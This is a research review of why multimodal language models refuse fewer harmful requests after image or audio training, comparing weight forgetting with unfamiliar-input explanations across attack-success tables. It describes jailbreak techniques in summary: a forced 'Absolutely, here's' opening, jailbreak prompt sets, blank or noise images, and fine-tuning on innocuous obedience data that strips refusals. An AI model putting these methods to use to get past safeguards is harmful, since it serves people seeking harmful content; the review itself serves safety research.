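# Why language models lose safety when they gain vision or audio: overwritten weights or unfamiliar inputs

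## What are the two explanations, and what does each predict?

A multimodal language model accepts images, audio or video as well as text, and answers in text. Developers usually build one by taking a finished text-only model, called the backbone, and training it further on images or recordings until it can answer questions about them. The result is called the adapted model. Most backbones have already gone through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help counterfeiting money.

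Adapted models often refuse fewer harmful requests than their backbones did. Some answer harmful text-only questions that the backbone refused, and many are more likely to answer when the question comes with an image, even a blank one. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful or non-refusing answer, so a lower ASR means a safer model.

In one of the two main explanations, learning to handle images overwrites the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that produced refusal. In the other, images and sound reach the model in a form that its safety training never covered. Overwritten weights need retraining or protection, while an unfamiliar input might need only a correction as it passes through the model.

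### How a multimodal model works

A vision-language model typically has a visual encoder, a projection layer and a language model (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*). The encoder is a separate neural network that turns a picture into a series of vectors, called image features. The projection layer, or projector, is a small trained network that converts those features into vectors of the size the language model uses for its text tokens (words and pieces of words). The language model, or backbone, then processes the image and text vectors together as one sequence. Audio models can use the same design with an audio encoder instead.

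Each text token has a fixed vector in the backbone's vocabulary table, and the backbone received these vectors as input throughout its safety training. The vectors that a projector produces from an image need not match any entry in that table.

Refusal comes from the backbone. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes refusal as a behavior that a model acquires only through further training on unsafe inputs, after its general training. Developers train the model to imitate refusals of harmful requests, or reward it for responses that human raters prefer. They do this routinely with text, but unsafe image-and-text examples are much harder to collect.

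At each layer, the model represents an input as a vector called its hidden state. After the training, the hidden states of refused requests differ from those of answered requests along a fairly consistent direction, called the refusal direction. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a boundary along this direction, beyond which the model refuses. A refusal therefore requires that the weights still carry out this computation and that they place the input beyond the boundary. In each of the two explanations, one of these conditions fails.

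Four designs matter for telling them apart. In order of how much of the backbone they change, they are:

- Projector with a frozen backbone: the developer trains the projector and leaves every weight of the backbone as it was.
- Gated cross-attention: the developer adds new layers through which the backbone reads image features, and a learned gate scales how much those layers contribute.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation): the developer trains a small low-rank addition to each chosen weight matrix and leaves the original matrix fixed.
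- Full fine-tuning: the developer lets training change every weight of the backbone.

According to *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), early vision-language models often kept the backbone frozen. Those models struggled on multimodal tasks, so later developers unfroze the backbone to improve performance. This makes the loss of refusal harder to study, because the frozen designs are more informative.

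### The two explanations and the four cells

The weight-forgetting explanation is that multimodal training changes the weights that produced refusal, so the adapted model loses part of its ability to refuse. Image-and-text training data contain few refusals, and little in the training reverses this change. On this account, the model answers the same request differently because its weights have changed.

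Under the unfamiliar-input explanation, the model still has the ability to refuse harmful requests, but the image keeps it from using that ability. An image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs on which the behaviour was trained. It moves the hidden state into a region that safety training did not reach, where a harmful request that the model would refuse as text falls on the answering side of the boundary. The model's response can therefore change with the form of the input even when the weights are identical.

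So there are two factors, the weights and the input, and each has two settings. Write A(weights, input) for the ASR under a given combination:

| | Text input | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | A(original, text): the backbone before any multimodal training | A(original, image): a frozen backbone that receives images |
| Changed weights | A(changed, text): the adapted model without an image | A(changed, image): the adapted model with an image |

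Two differences follow from the table.

Text-side loss = A(changed, text) − A(original, text)

Image-side loss = A(changed, image) − A(changed, text)

Adding them cancels A(changed, text) and leaves A(changed, image) − A(original, text). This is the total loss from the safety-trained text model to the finished multimodal model shown an image. The same definitions apply to audio, with sound in place of the image.

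Lee and colleagues give figures for three of the four cells. Their backbone, Llama 2 Chat 7B, had an average ASR of 10.4% on harmful text. After multimodal training, it had an average ASR of 54.4% on the same text benchmarks and 96.2% on benchmarks with images. The text-side loss is therefore 44.0 points and the image-side loss 41.8, for a total of 85.8. The image-side figure is rough because the image benchmarks contain different requests, which may account for some of the gap. Measuring this loss cleanly requires the same requests in both forms. Zhang and colleagues used such pairs and checked them with two other models. GPT-5.4-mini classified 97% of the unsafe pairs as sharing the same intent, and Gemini-3-Flash classified 98% that way.

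The fourth cell, A(original, image), is necessarily blank in the results of Lee and colleagues because a text-only backbone cannot take an image. Attaching the finished projector to the original weights would not help, since that projector was trained to work with the new ones. Only a frozen design fills the cell, because its backbone receives images while its weights remain unchanged since safety training.

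Without that cell the image-side loss is easy to misread. It is a difference between two measurements on changed weights, so it can include damage that shows only when an image is present. Take invented numbers: the backbone has an ASR of 10% on text, a frozen version has 30% with images, and a fully fine-tuned version has 40% on text and 90% with images. The image-side loss is 50 points. Yet images cost the undamaged weights only 20 points, and the other 30 appear only when changed weights and image input come together. Neither explanation can claim those 30 points for itself. (Even this comparison assumes that the two versions have equally good projectors, which separate training does not guarantee.)

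A model's refusal rate on text also limits how far adding an image can reduce it, so a model that already answers most harmful text can show only a small drop. In the paired test by Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 refused 41.56% of unsafe requests as text and 0.62% with an image, while Qwen2.5-VL went from 82.00% to 49.79%. The two drops look similar in percentage points (40.94 and 32.21), but LLaVA-1.5 lost nearly all the refusal it had, while Qwen2.5-VL lost about two fifths.

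### What each explanation predicts

If forgetting is the cause, the model should also refuse fewer harmful requests in plain text after adaptation, because the same weights process text and images. This loss should grow as training does more damage to the weights that refusal depends on. The number of weights a method updates is at best a proxy for that damage, since a small change to those weights could reduce refusal more than a large change elsewhere. Testing the prediction is only useful if researchers measure the damage by something other than lost refusal, such as the number of training steps or, as Lee and colleagues did, the similarity of each layer before and after adaptation.

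The forgetting explanation also predicts that a frozen model loses no safety, since none of its weights have been overwritten. For text inputs, this is true whichever explanation is right, because text never passes through the projector and a frozen backbone given only text runs the same computation as it did before the projector was added. (The same is true of gated cross-attention if the added layers contribute nothing when there is no image.) Intact text refusal in a frozen model is therefore not evidence for either explanation. The prediction has to be tested on image inputs, where forgetting predicts that A(original, image) equals A(original, text).

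The unfamiliar-input explanation instead predicts that A(original, image) will be higher than A(original, text), even though no weights have changed. It also predicts that adapted models of every design will keep refusing harmful text about as often as their backbones. Finally, it predicts that refusal will recover without retraining if the input becomes more like text. For example, a researcher can replace the picture with a written caption, or shift the hidden states of image inputs towards those that text produces.

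If unfamiliar inputs cause the safety loss, making the input text-like should lower the attack success rate only to A(changed, text), the adapted model's own level on text, because it undoes only the image's effect. If that level is still above the backbone's, the difference is safety lost on text, which unfamiliar input does not explain. Captions are also an imperfect test because they can leave out the detail that made the picture dangerous, and the model may then answer harmlessly only because the question is no longer harmful.

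The two explanations are compatible. Training can remove part of a model's refusal behavior, and images can fail to trigger what remains, in which case both losses are positive. A text-side loss near zero in models whose weights changed would count against forgetting as a general cause. Unfamiliar input would be a weaker explanation if frozen models refused as well with images as without them.

### How researchers score attack success

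Every cell in the table depends on a judge, the procedure for deciding whether an answer counts as a successful attack. The simplest judge searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Zong and colleagues used this method for their main results. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

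Phrase matching detects whether the model declined, while a safety classifier detects whether the output is harmful. In an example from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for fake news wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. Phrase matching counts this response as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase.

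Phrase lists both miss refusals and flag normal answers as refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared one list with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language, and each miss inflates the ASR. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026), Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot audited their own earlier results on eight vision-language models and found the opposite error. Many of the runs put a safety instruction before the question, and the models repeated its wording in otherwise normal answers. The list flagged 7,532 of 28,000 answers to harmless questions as refusals, while a language-model judge put the true number at about 138. Repeating the instruction's wording in answers to harmful requests would make a model look safer than it is.

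Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama models gave to harmful requests with an adversarial suffix attached. Llama 3's attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. One classifier put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, and another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, so the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. A human annotator found almost no difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%). Those figures come from only one person, but the disagreement among the judges does not depend on them.

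One study's ASR therefore cannot be subtracted from another's. Llama 2 Chat 7B has an ASR of 0.00% on plain harmful instructions in the results of Zong and colleagues and 10.4% in those of Lee and colleagues, but the two studies used different requests and judges. The number of attempts also affects the ASR. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that sampled 392 responses per request and in effect counted the request as a success if any response was harmful. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, the request would count as a success about 98% of the time.

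Differences within one study are safer, though not automatically sound. Let α be the true rate of attack success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected score is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in two cells, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). This makes the difference smaller but doesn't change its sign, as long as the judge is better than chance. If the error rates differ between the cells, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected scores are 46% and 60%.

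This problem can affect image-side loss because models write different kinds of answers when given a picture. Zhang and colleagues sorted four open models' non-refusing answers to harmful image requests and found that between 1.16% (Qwen2.5-VL) and 16.10% (LLaVA-1.5) were off topic. Scoring with a phrase list would count all of those as successful attacks. Judges tend to agree on what a refusal is. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges agreed on refusal for 97.9% of one model's responses and 99.3% of another's, but they agreed far less on which answers were unsafe.

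### Who argues for which

Zong and colleagues argued for forgetting after giving the same text to backbone language models and to the models built on them. Lee and colleagues found that unsafe responses to text rose even though they had filtered unsafe text and images out of the training data, so harmful examples are unlikely to be the whole cause. Neither group treats forgetting as the full explanation, and Zong and colleagues list images as a second source of risk.

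In support of the unfamiliar-inputs explanation, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* that an image pulls hidden states away from the distribution for which the backbone was optimised. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Risk Awareness Injection* that the backbone has safety knowledge, but visual features dilute the signal of risk. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) attributes the failure to a drift that makes refused and answered requests harder to separate along the refusal direction. Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim, that this kind of shift is the root cause "rather than a lack of safety capability".

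The comparison behind that last claim does not fully support it. Zhang and colleagues tested adapted models with and without images but did not test the backbones. Liu and colleagues did the same, although they label their text-only results as the backbone's; those figures belong in the cell A(changed, text). Comparing an adapted model's results with and without images cannot detect a loss of safety on text, however large. LLaVA-1.5 refused only 41.56% of the unsafe text requests, but the comparison does not include its backbone's refusal rate on those requests.

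## Does training on images weaken refusal of plain text?

Adapted models answer more harmful text requests than the language models they were built from, even when they receive no image. The measured increase ranges from almost nothing to 47 percentage points, depending mainly on which requests the researchers used. These tests involve no image, so the changed weights are the likely cause. It is harder to tell whether training on images contributed, because training a safety-trained model on ordinary text also weakens refusal.

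### The same requests before and after image training

Zong and colleagues compared three vision-language models with their backbones by giving each pair the same requests without images. Two of the models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model whose developers started from Vicuna and trained all its weights. Vicuna is a version of Llama 2 trained on ChatGPT conversations that users posted to ShareGPT. The third model was MiniGPT-v2, whose developers started from Llama 2 Chat 7B and used LoRA.

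The requests came from two public sets. AdvBench contains 500 harmful instructions, which the researchers ran once as written and once with an added line telling the model to answer with "Absolutely, here's". XSTest contains 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to shoot a photo. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered. The researchers counted any response without a refusal phrase as an answer.

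| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, added line | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.50 | 74.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.50 | 91.20 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.50 | 75.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.00 | 85.20 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.00 | 68.40 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.50 | 88.80 |

Every figure is higher after image training, but some of the increases are small. On plain AdvBench, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered only about 16 more of the 500 requests than Vicuna did. It answered 53 of the 200 harmful XSTest questions, compared with 19 for Vicuna.

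The models also answered more of the harmless questions. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 17.0 points more of the harmful XSTest questions than Vicuna and 17.2 points more of the harmless ones, so the gap between the two rates barely changed, from 64.5 to 64.7 points. In the other two pairs the gap widened. On XSTest, then, image training made these models more willing to answer both kinds of question, as if their threshold for refusing had risen, but no worse at telling the two kinds apart. Some of the lost refusals were mistakes, since Vicuna 7B had refused 26% of the harmless questions.

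Zong and colleagues also scored the answers with Llama Guard, an earlier version of the classifier that Lee and colleagues used. The safety loss remained for the 7B pair, whose ASR rose from 2.50% to 6.92% on plain AdvBench and from 1.50% to 11.00% on harmful XSTest questions, and for MiniGPT-v2, whose ASR rose from 2.12% to 12.50% on plain AdvBench. The loss almost disappeared for the 13B pair, whose ASR went from 0.19% to 0.38% on plain AdvBench and was 1.00% for both models on XSTest. Most of the larger model's extra answers were either harmless or harmful in ways that Llama Guard missed. Llama Guard did miss some harmful answers, including a fake product review that LLaVA-1.5 13B wrote on request.

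Both models in each pair received the same requests, but their full inputs may have differed. The researchers used each model's default system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message) and supplied a neutral one where a model had none. If a backbone's default prompt included an instruction to be careful and the adapted model's did not, part of the gap comes from that difference. This matters most for MiniGPT-v2, because Meta's original default prompt for Llama 2 Chat included an instruction to answer safely.

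### Harmful examples in the training data

Image training might weaken refusal because some of the training examples are harmful. Much of the instruction data for these models comes from other language models, and nobody had checked all of it. When Zong and colleagues ran Llama Guard over LLaVA-1.5's training data, it flagged 247 examples, including explicit sexual material, insults aimed at particular religions, references to drug abuse and jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get a model past its refusals).

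They removed the flagged examples and trained LLaVA-1.5 again. By refusal-phrase scoring, the 7B model's ASR fell from 6.45% to 5.77% on plain AdvBench and from 26.5% to 22.5% on harmful XSTest questions. Retraining thus recovered roughly a fifth of the safety loss on AdvBench and a quarter on XSTest. The 13B model recovered more on XSTest, where its ASR fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, compared with 5.5% for its backbone.

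Even this partial recovery depends on the judge. With Llama Guard as the judge, the cleaned 7B model did better on XSTest (8.00%, down from 11.00%) but worse on plain AdvBench (9.42%, up from 6.92%). The AdvBench results changed by about a dozen requests under Llama Guard and a few under the other judge, and ordinary variation between training runs could produce changes that small.

The loss that remained after cleaning might come from harmful examples that Llama Guard failed to flag. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on only ten harmful examples. But those ten made up the whole training set, while any that remained in LLaVA's data were a tiny fraction of it.

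Lee and colleagues removed every example whose text Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe or whose image a separate detector flagged as unsuitable. The 44.0-point loss they found on text is probably too large for a few missed examples to explain.

A filter for harmful content also cannot catch everything that weakens refusal, because data with no harmful content can still teach a model to answer everything. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations that contained nothing toxic but trained the model to put obedience first. None of the moderation systems they tried flagged them. After training on these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harmfulness score to 87.3% of harmful requests. Image instruction data are far less extreme, but they too consist largely of requests followed by helpful answers.

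### Loss of refusal without general damage

Lee and colleagues followed the LLaVA-1.5 recipe, using Llama 2 Chat 7B as the language model. In the first stage they trained only the projector. In the second they trained the projector and the whole language model on instructions about images, testing the model every 400 steps. The attack success rate on text rose as training went on.

The model's hidden states changed along with its behaviour. The researchers gave harmful questions to the original and adapted models and compared their hidden states at each layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Similarity stayed close to 1 in the earliest layers but fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusal, and to about 0.2 in the deepest layers. It continued to fall from early to late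 training.

This fits the prediction that refusal weakens as the weights change more. But it is not an independent test, because a model about to answer a question will have different hidden states from one about to refuse it, whatever made it stop refusing. Freezing layers 6 to 14 reduced the loss of refusal, while freezing the layers above or below did not, which is better evidence that particular layers matter.

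The loss does not seem to grow indefinitely. Lee and colleagues also adapted Vicuna 7B, and a further round of training on image conversations barely changed its text ASR (58.7% before, 57.6% after). Qi and colleagues found that training for more epochs (complete passes through a text dataset) did not necessarily make a model more harmful. They suspect that training a model for too long makes it worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

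In the Llama 2 experiment, image training weakened refusal much more than other abilities. Lee and colleagues ran seven benchmarks covering factual knowledge, common sense, mathematics and languages other than English. The average score was 51.4% both before and after image training. Four scores fell by at most 2.0 points, and three rose by at most 2.9.

General damage to the language model therefore cannot explain the rise in its text ASR, because such damage should also have made the model worse at arithmetic and trivia. One plausible reason is that image instruction data keep exercising the skills those tasks need, such as reading a question and recalling facts, but contain almost no requests that the model should refuse. Refusal may also be easier to lose because developers add it late, with comparatively little training.

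The benchmarks do not show whether the adapted model has stopped recognising harmful requests or still recognises them but refuses less often. Its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, so the training made it less inclined to refuse in general. The results for harmless XSTest questions in the comparison by Zong and colleagues also suggest this.

How much image training appears to weaken abilities other than refusal depends on the model and the benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from elementary science to law, Zong and colleagues found a drop from 48.55% for Vicuna 7B to 36.52% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The 13B pair fell from 54.54% to 44.72%. Scores for answering open-ended instructions barely changed in either pair. The Llama 2 experiment did not include MMLU, so its finding that image training spares other abilities applies only to those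 covered by its seven benchmarks.

### Why the measured losses differ so much

The choice of model does not explain the difference in size, because both groups tested the pair of Vicuna 7B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. Zong and colleagues measured a rise from 3.28% to 6.45% on plain AdvBench. Lee and colleagues measured one from 11.6% to 58.7% on their own text benchmarks. (They report exactly the same scores for the public LLaVA-1.5 7B and for the version they trained from Vicuna, so these are best read as one result rather than two.)

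Most of the difference comes from which requests were tested. Lee and colleagues' text score combines SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, with WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are worded to get past refusal. For the Llama 2 pair, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak. The reported average of 54.4% implies that WildJailbreak makes up about 88% of the score. The headline loss of 44.0 points therefore mostly reflects jailbreak prompts, and the loss on SorryBench alone is 19.7 points.

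A test can detect a loss of refusal only if it includes requests that the backbone refuses and the adapted model answers. Plain AdvBench requests are so blunt that both Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 refuse nearly all of them. When the line "Absolutely, here's" is added, Vicuna 7B answers 69.42% even before image training, which leaves less room for an increase. WildJailbreak falls between these extremes for Llama 2 Chat, which resists most of its prompts before image training and fewer than half afterwards.

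The choice of judge matters less on AdvBench than on harmful XSTest questions. Using Llama Guard instead of refusal phrases raises the 7B pair's loss from 3.2 to 4.4 points on AdvBench but lowers it from 17.0 to 9.5 points on XSTest. Lee and colleagues used a later version of Llama Guard, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much of the difference in results is due to the judge. Their paper also reports two text ASRs for the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model, 54.4% in the main results and 58.6% in a separate experiment.

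How much image training weakens refusal of plain text therefore depends on the model and the prompt. Refusal drops by a point or two for blunt requests to a model like LLaVA-1.5 13B, but it can drop by nearly 50 points for jailbreak prompts to a 7B model.

### A comparison that always included an image

People often cite a third study as evidence for forgetting. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. It used 40 questions about prohibited activities, each asked alone and after each of four jailbreak prompts, for a total of 200 requests per backbone.

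The researchers labelled all 1,800 responses by hand as refusals, neutral, harmful or not applicable. Hand labelling avoids the weaknesses of phrase lists, but the researchers agreed only moderately on a shared sample of 100 responses (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement). All three adapted models gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. LLaVA produced 27.5% more harmful content than Vicuna with a jailbreak prompt and 6% more without one. The 6% figure is based on 40 questions, so it reflects very few answers.

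Pantazopoulos and colleagues never tested the adapted models on text alone, as they acknowledge. They paired each question with either a related photograph or a plain white image, which they intended as a stand-in for text without visual context. The safety loss they measured could therefore come partly or entirely from the unfamiliar input rather than from overwritten weights.

The researchers' results suggest that the white image itself affected how safe the answers were. With jailbreak prompts, it led to more harmful answers than a related photograph did, but without them the photograph was worse. The researchers think forgetting during image training is the most plausible explanation for the loss of safety, but present this as a hypothesis. Their study confirms that the finished models are less safe than their backbones, but does not show how much of the difference would remain if the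 models were given only text.

### Images or any further training?

The results on plain text show that refusal weakens during image training, but not that the images cause it. LLaVA-1.5's training data also includes text-only ShareGPT conversations, and InternLM-XComposer2's includes text-only instructions. Even without that text, image training is further training on thousands of helpful answers, which could be enough to weaken refusal.

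Qi and colleagues tested how much well-intentioned training weakens a model's refusal. They trained Llama 2 Chat 7B separately on three datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general text instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images. Each run made one pass through its data with the same learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and batch size (how many examples go into each step). GPT-4 then scored the answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

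| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (text) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (text) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Training on text alone caused most of the loss of refusal that training on image data caused. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could train only on the text datasets, went from a harmful response rate of 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly.

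However, the three Llama 2 runs do not isolate the effect of images. LLaVA-Instruct supplied about 80,000 examples, compared with roughly 50,000 for Alpaca and 15,000 for Dolly. Refusals and other safety-related examples were also removed from the text datasets before training, which probably made those datasets more damaging. During testing, the image-trained model received each harmful request with an image of random noise, so the input as well as the weights may have contributed to its 18.8%.

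Small choices in training can matter more than the gap between the text and image results. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, fine-tuning on Alpaca alone raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate to as much as 46.4%. With the original settings, Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca answered only 5.2% of AdvBench requests, as measured by refusal-phrase scoring. Here too, the loss of safety was smaller on AdvBench than on other requests.

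The kinds of requests affected also suggest a common cause. Qi and colleagues sorted their requests into 11 categories and found that training weakened refusal much more in some than in others. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, whether the training data were text (Alpaca or Dolly) or images with text (LLaVA-Instruct). If images damaged refusal differently, the image-trained model might have shown a different pattern. The researchers suggest that refusal in these categories was weaker from the start, perhaps because the original safety training covered them less.

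They offer two reasons why harmless data would weaken refusal. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning. The second is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which training on helpful answers makes the model more likely to answer and less likely to refuse. The increase in answers to harmless XSTest questions fits the second reason well, though forgetting could also cause it. Both mechanisms change the weights, so both count as weight forgetting.

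Researchers could separate the effect of images from that of further training by training copies of one backbone on the same examples for the same number of steps, giving one copy the images and another written descriptions of them. Testing the copies on identical text would show whether the images had an effect beyond that of further training. Zong and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Pantazopoulos and colleagues compared image-trained models only with their backbones, and the three datasets in the Llama 2 experiment differ in too many ways to serve as this control.

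If training on written descriptions weakened refusal as much as training on images, developers could borrow methods that already protect refusal during text training. If images did more damage, those methods might prevent only part of the loss. The answer would matter less for deciding whether forgetting explains the loss than for choosing a remedy.

The backbones in all these before-and-after comparisons date from 2023 and early 2024, so the loss may differ in size for models with more extensive safety training. Lee and colleagues tested three somewhat newer vision-language models on text and found ASRs of 55.8% for LLaVA-NeXT 8B, 56.1% for MiniCPM-V 2.6 and 85.5% for Phi-3-Vision. They did not test the corresponding backbones, so Phi-3-Vision's high ASR could mean that image training removed most of its refusal or that its backbone already answered most of these requests.

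## Does updating fewer weights protect refusal?

Training a smaller part of the backbone does not reliably protect refusal. In the most direct comparison, versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained with LoRA answered more harmful text requests than fully fine-tuned versions, even though LoRA trains far fewer weights. In another experiment, freezing nine layers preserved some refusal, while freezing seventeen others preserved none. The choice of weights and the content of the training data seem to matter more than the number of weights trained.

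### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix W takes in a vector a and puts out a vector h = Wa. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

h = (W + BA)a

If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B is n_out × r and A is r × n_in, where r is the rank, which the developer chooses. LoRA trains r(n_in + n_out) numbers for W, while full fine-tuning trains n_in × n_out.

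*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a matrix width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as examples. A square matrix of that width has 16,777,216 entries, and at that rank LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for it, or 0.39% as many. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that LoRA can cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that training fewer weights causes less forgetting because extensive updates disrupt the original safety training. If that is right, LoRA should be safer than full fine-tuning, low ranks should be safer than high ones, and each additional frozen layer should help.

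Training few numbers can still change a matrix a great deal. The product BA usually has non-zero entries throughout, so adding it to W changes almost every entry of W. The rank of BA limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not how large it is.

A low LoRA rank may not protect refusal, because refusal may depend on very few directions in the model's activations. Suppose it depends on only one, given by a unit vector u. Adding −uuᵀW to a weight matrix W removes the component of the matrix's output along u. This change has rank 1, so LoRA can represent it at any rank. However, there is no particular reason to expect training on images to find exactly this change.

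LoRA can also add refusal about as well as full fine-tuning can. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that the two methods made text models similarly safe, and that those trained with LoRA kept more of their reasoning ability. When Zong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 7B extra safety training, the share of harmful XSTest questions it answered fell from 26.5% to 6.0% with full fine-tuning and to 5.0% with LoRA. LoRA can presumably remove as much refusal as it can add.

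### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Zong and colleagues compared LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the same backbones and training data. They trained both versions again without the 247 examples that Llama Guard flagged as harmful. The table gives the percentage of text requests each model answered, counting a reply as an answer if it contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, added line | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
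|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.50 | 91.20 |
| 7B, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.00 | 88.00 |
| 7B, full, cleaned data | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.50 | 83.06 |
| 7B, LoRA, cleaned data | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.50 | 88.00 |
| 13B, full | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.00 | 85.20 |
| 13B, LoRA | 4.42 | 82.69 | 14.50 | 86.00 |
| 13B, full, cleaned data | 1.73 | 63.46 | 6.50 | 83.20 |
| 13B, LoRA, cleaned data | 0.96 | 63.27 | 10.50 | 84.80 |

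With the original data, the LoRA version answered modestly more harmful requests than the fully fine-tuned version at both sizes and on all three tests. On plain AdvBench, for example, the 7B LoRA model answered about 21 more of the 500 requests. The two 7B versions had similar average scores on image tasks (60.33 for LoRA and 61.42 for full fine-tuning), so the LoRA version was less safe without being better at vision.

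With the cleaned data, most of the difference disappeared. The 7B models answered 5.96% and 5.77% of plain AdvBench requests, a gap of about one request. Cleaning undid 63% of the LoRA model's safety loss on this test, compared with 21% of the fully fine-tuned model's. One difference remained at 13B, where the LoRA model still answered 10.5% of harmful XSTest questions and the fully fine-tuned model answered 6.5%.

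On XSTest, the fully fine-tuned 7B model's answer rate was about 65 points higher for harmless questions than for harmful ones, about the same gap as Vicuna's. The 7B LoRA model answered more of the harmful questions but fewer of the harmless ones, so its gap was only 57.0 points. It had become worse at telling the two kinds apart, as well as more willing to answer. With cleaned data, its gap was 66.5 points. The 13B LoRA model did not have this problem, even with the original data.

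MiniGPT-v2, whose developers also used LoRA, is further evidence that LoRA does not guarantee safety. Its rise from 0% to 19.04% on plain AdvBench was the largest in the comparison. This result does not establish that LoRA was worse than full fine-tuning, because the comparison has no fully fine-tuned MiniGPT-v2, and the model differs from LLaVA in its backbone, projector and training data.

### Why LoRA might lose more refusal

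Zong and colleagues found the result surprising. They suggest that LoRA learns better from small amounts of data than full fine-tuning does, so it picks up the few harmful examples more easily. They take the similar results on cleaned data as confirmation.

The 247 examples flagged as harmful made up roughly 0.04% of LLaVA's training data, based on the researchers' estimate that their own 2,000 safety images would make up about 0.3% of it. Both methods trained on this same large dataset, so the explanation works only if LoRA is especially sensitive to rare examples within a large dataset. This is a stronger claim than that LoRA learns well from a small dataset.

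How well this explanation fits depends on the judge. When Llama Guard scored the answers to plain AdvBench requests, cleaning lowered the 7B LoRA model's ASR from 12.40% to 8.80%, but the fully fine-tuned model's rose to 9.42%. The two models still ended up close together, but partly because the fully fine-tuned one got worse, which removing harmful examples should not cause. At 13B, cleaning changed neither model's ASR, which stayed at 1.00% for LoRA and 0.38% for full fine-tuning.

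The methods may also have used different learning rates. In the safety-training runs for LLaVA, the learning rate was 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, a 20-fold difference. Developers often choose a higher rate for LoRA, and the two rates are not directly comparable because LoRA updates A and B instead of W. But if the original LLaVA runs differed in a similar way, some of LoRA's extra loss of safety could come from more aggressive training.

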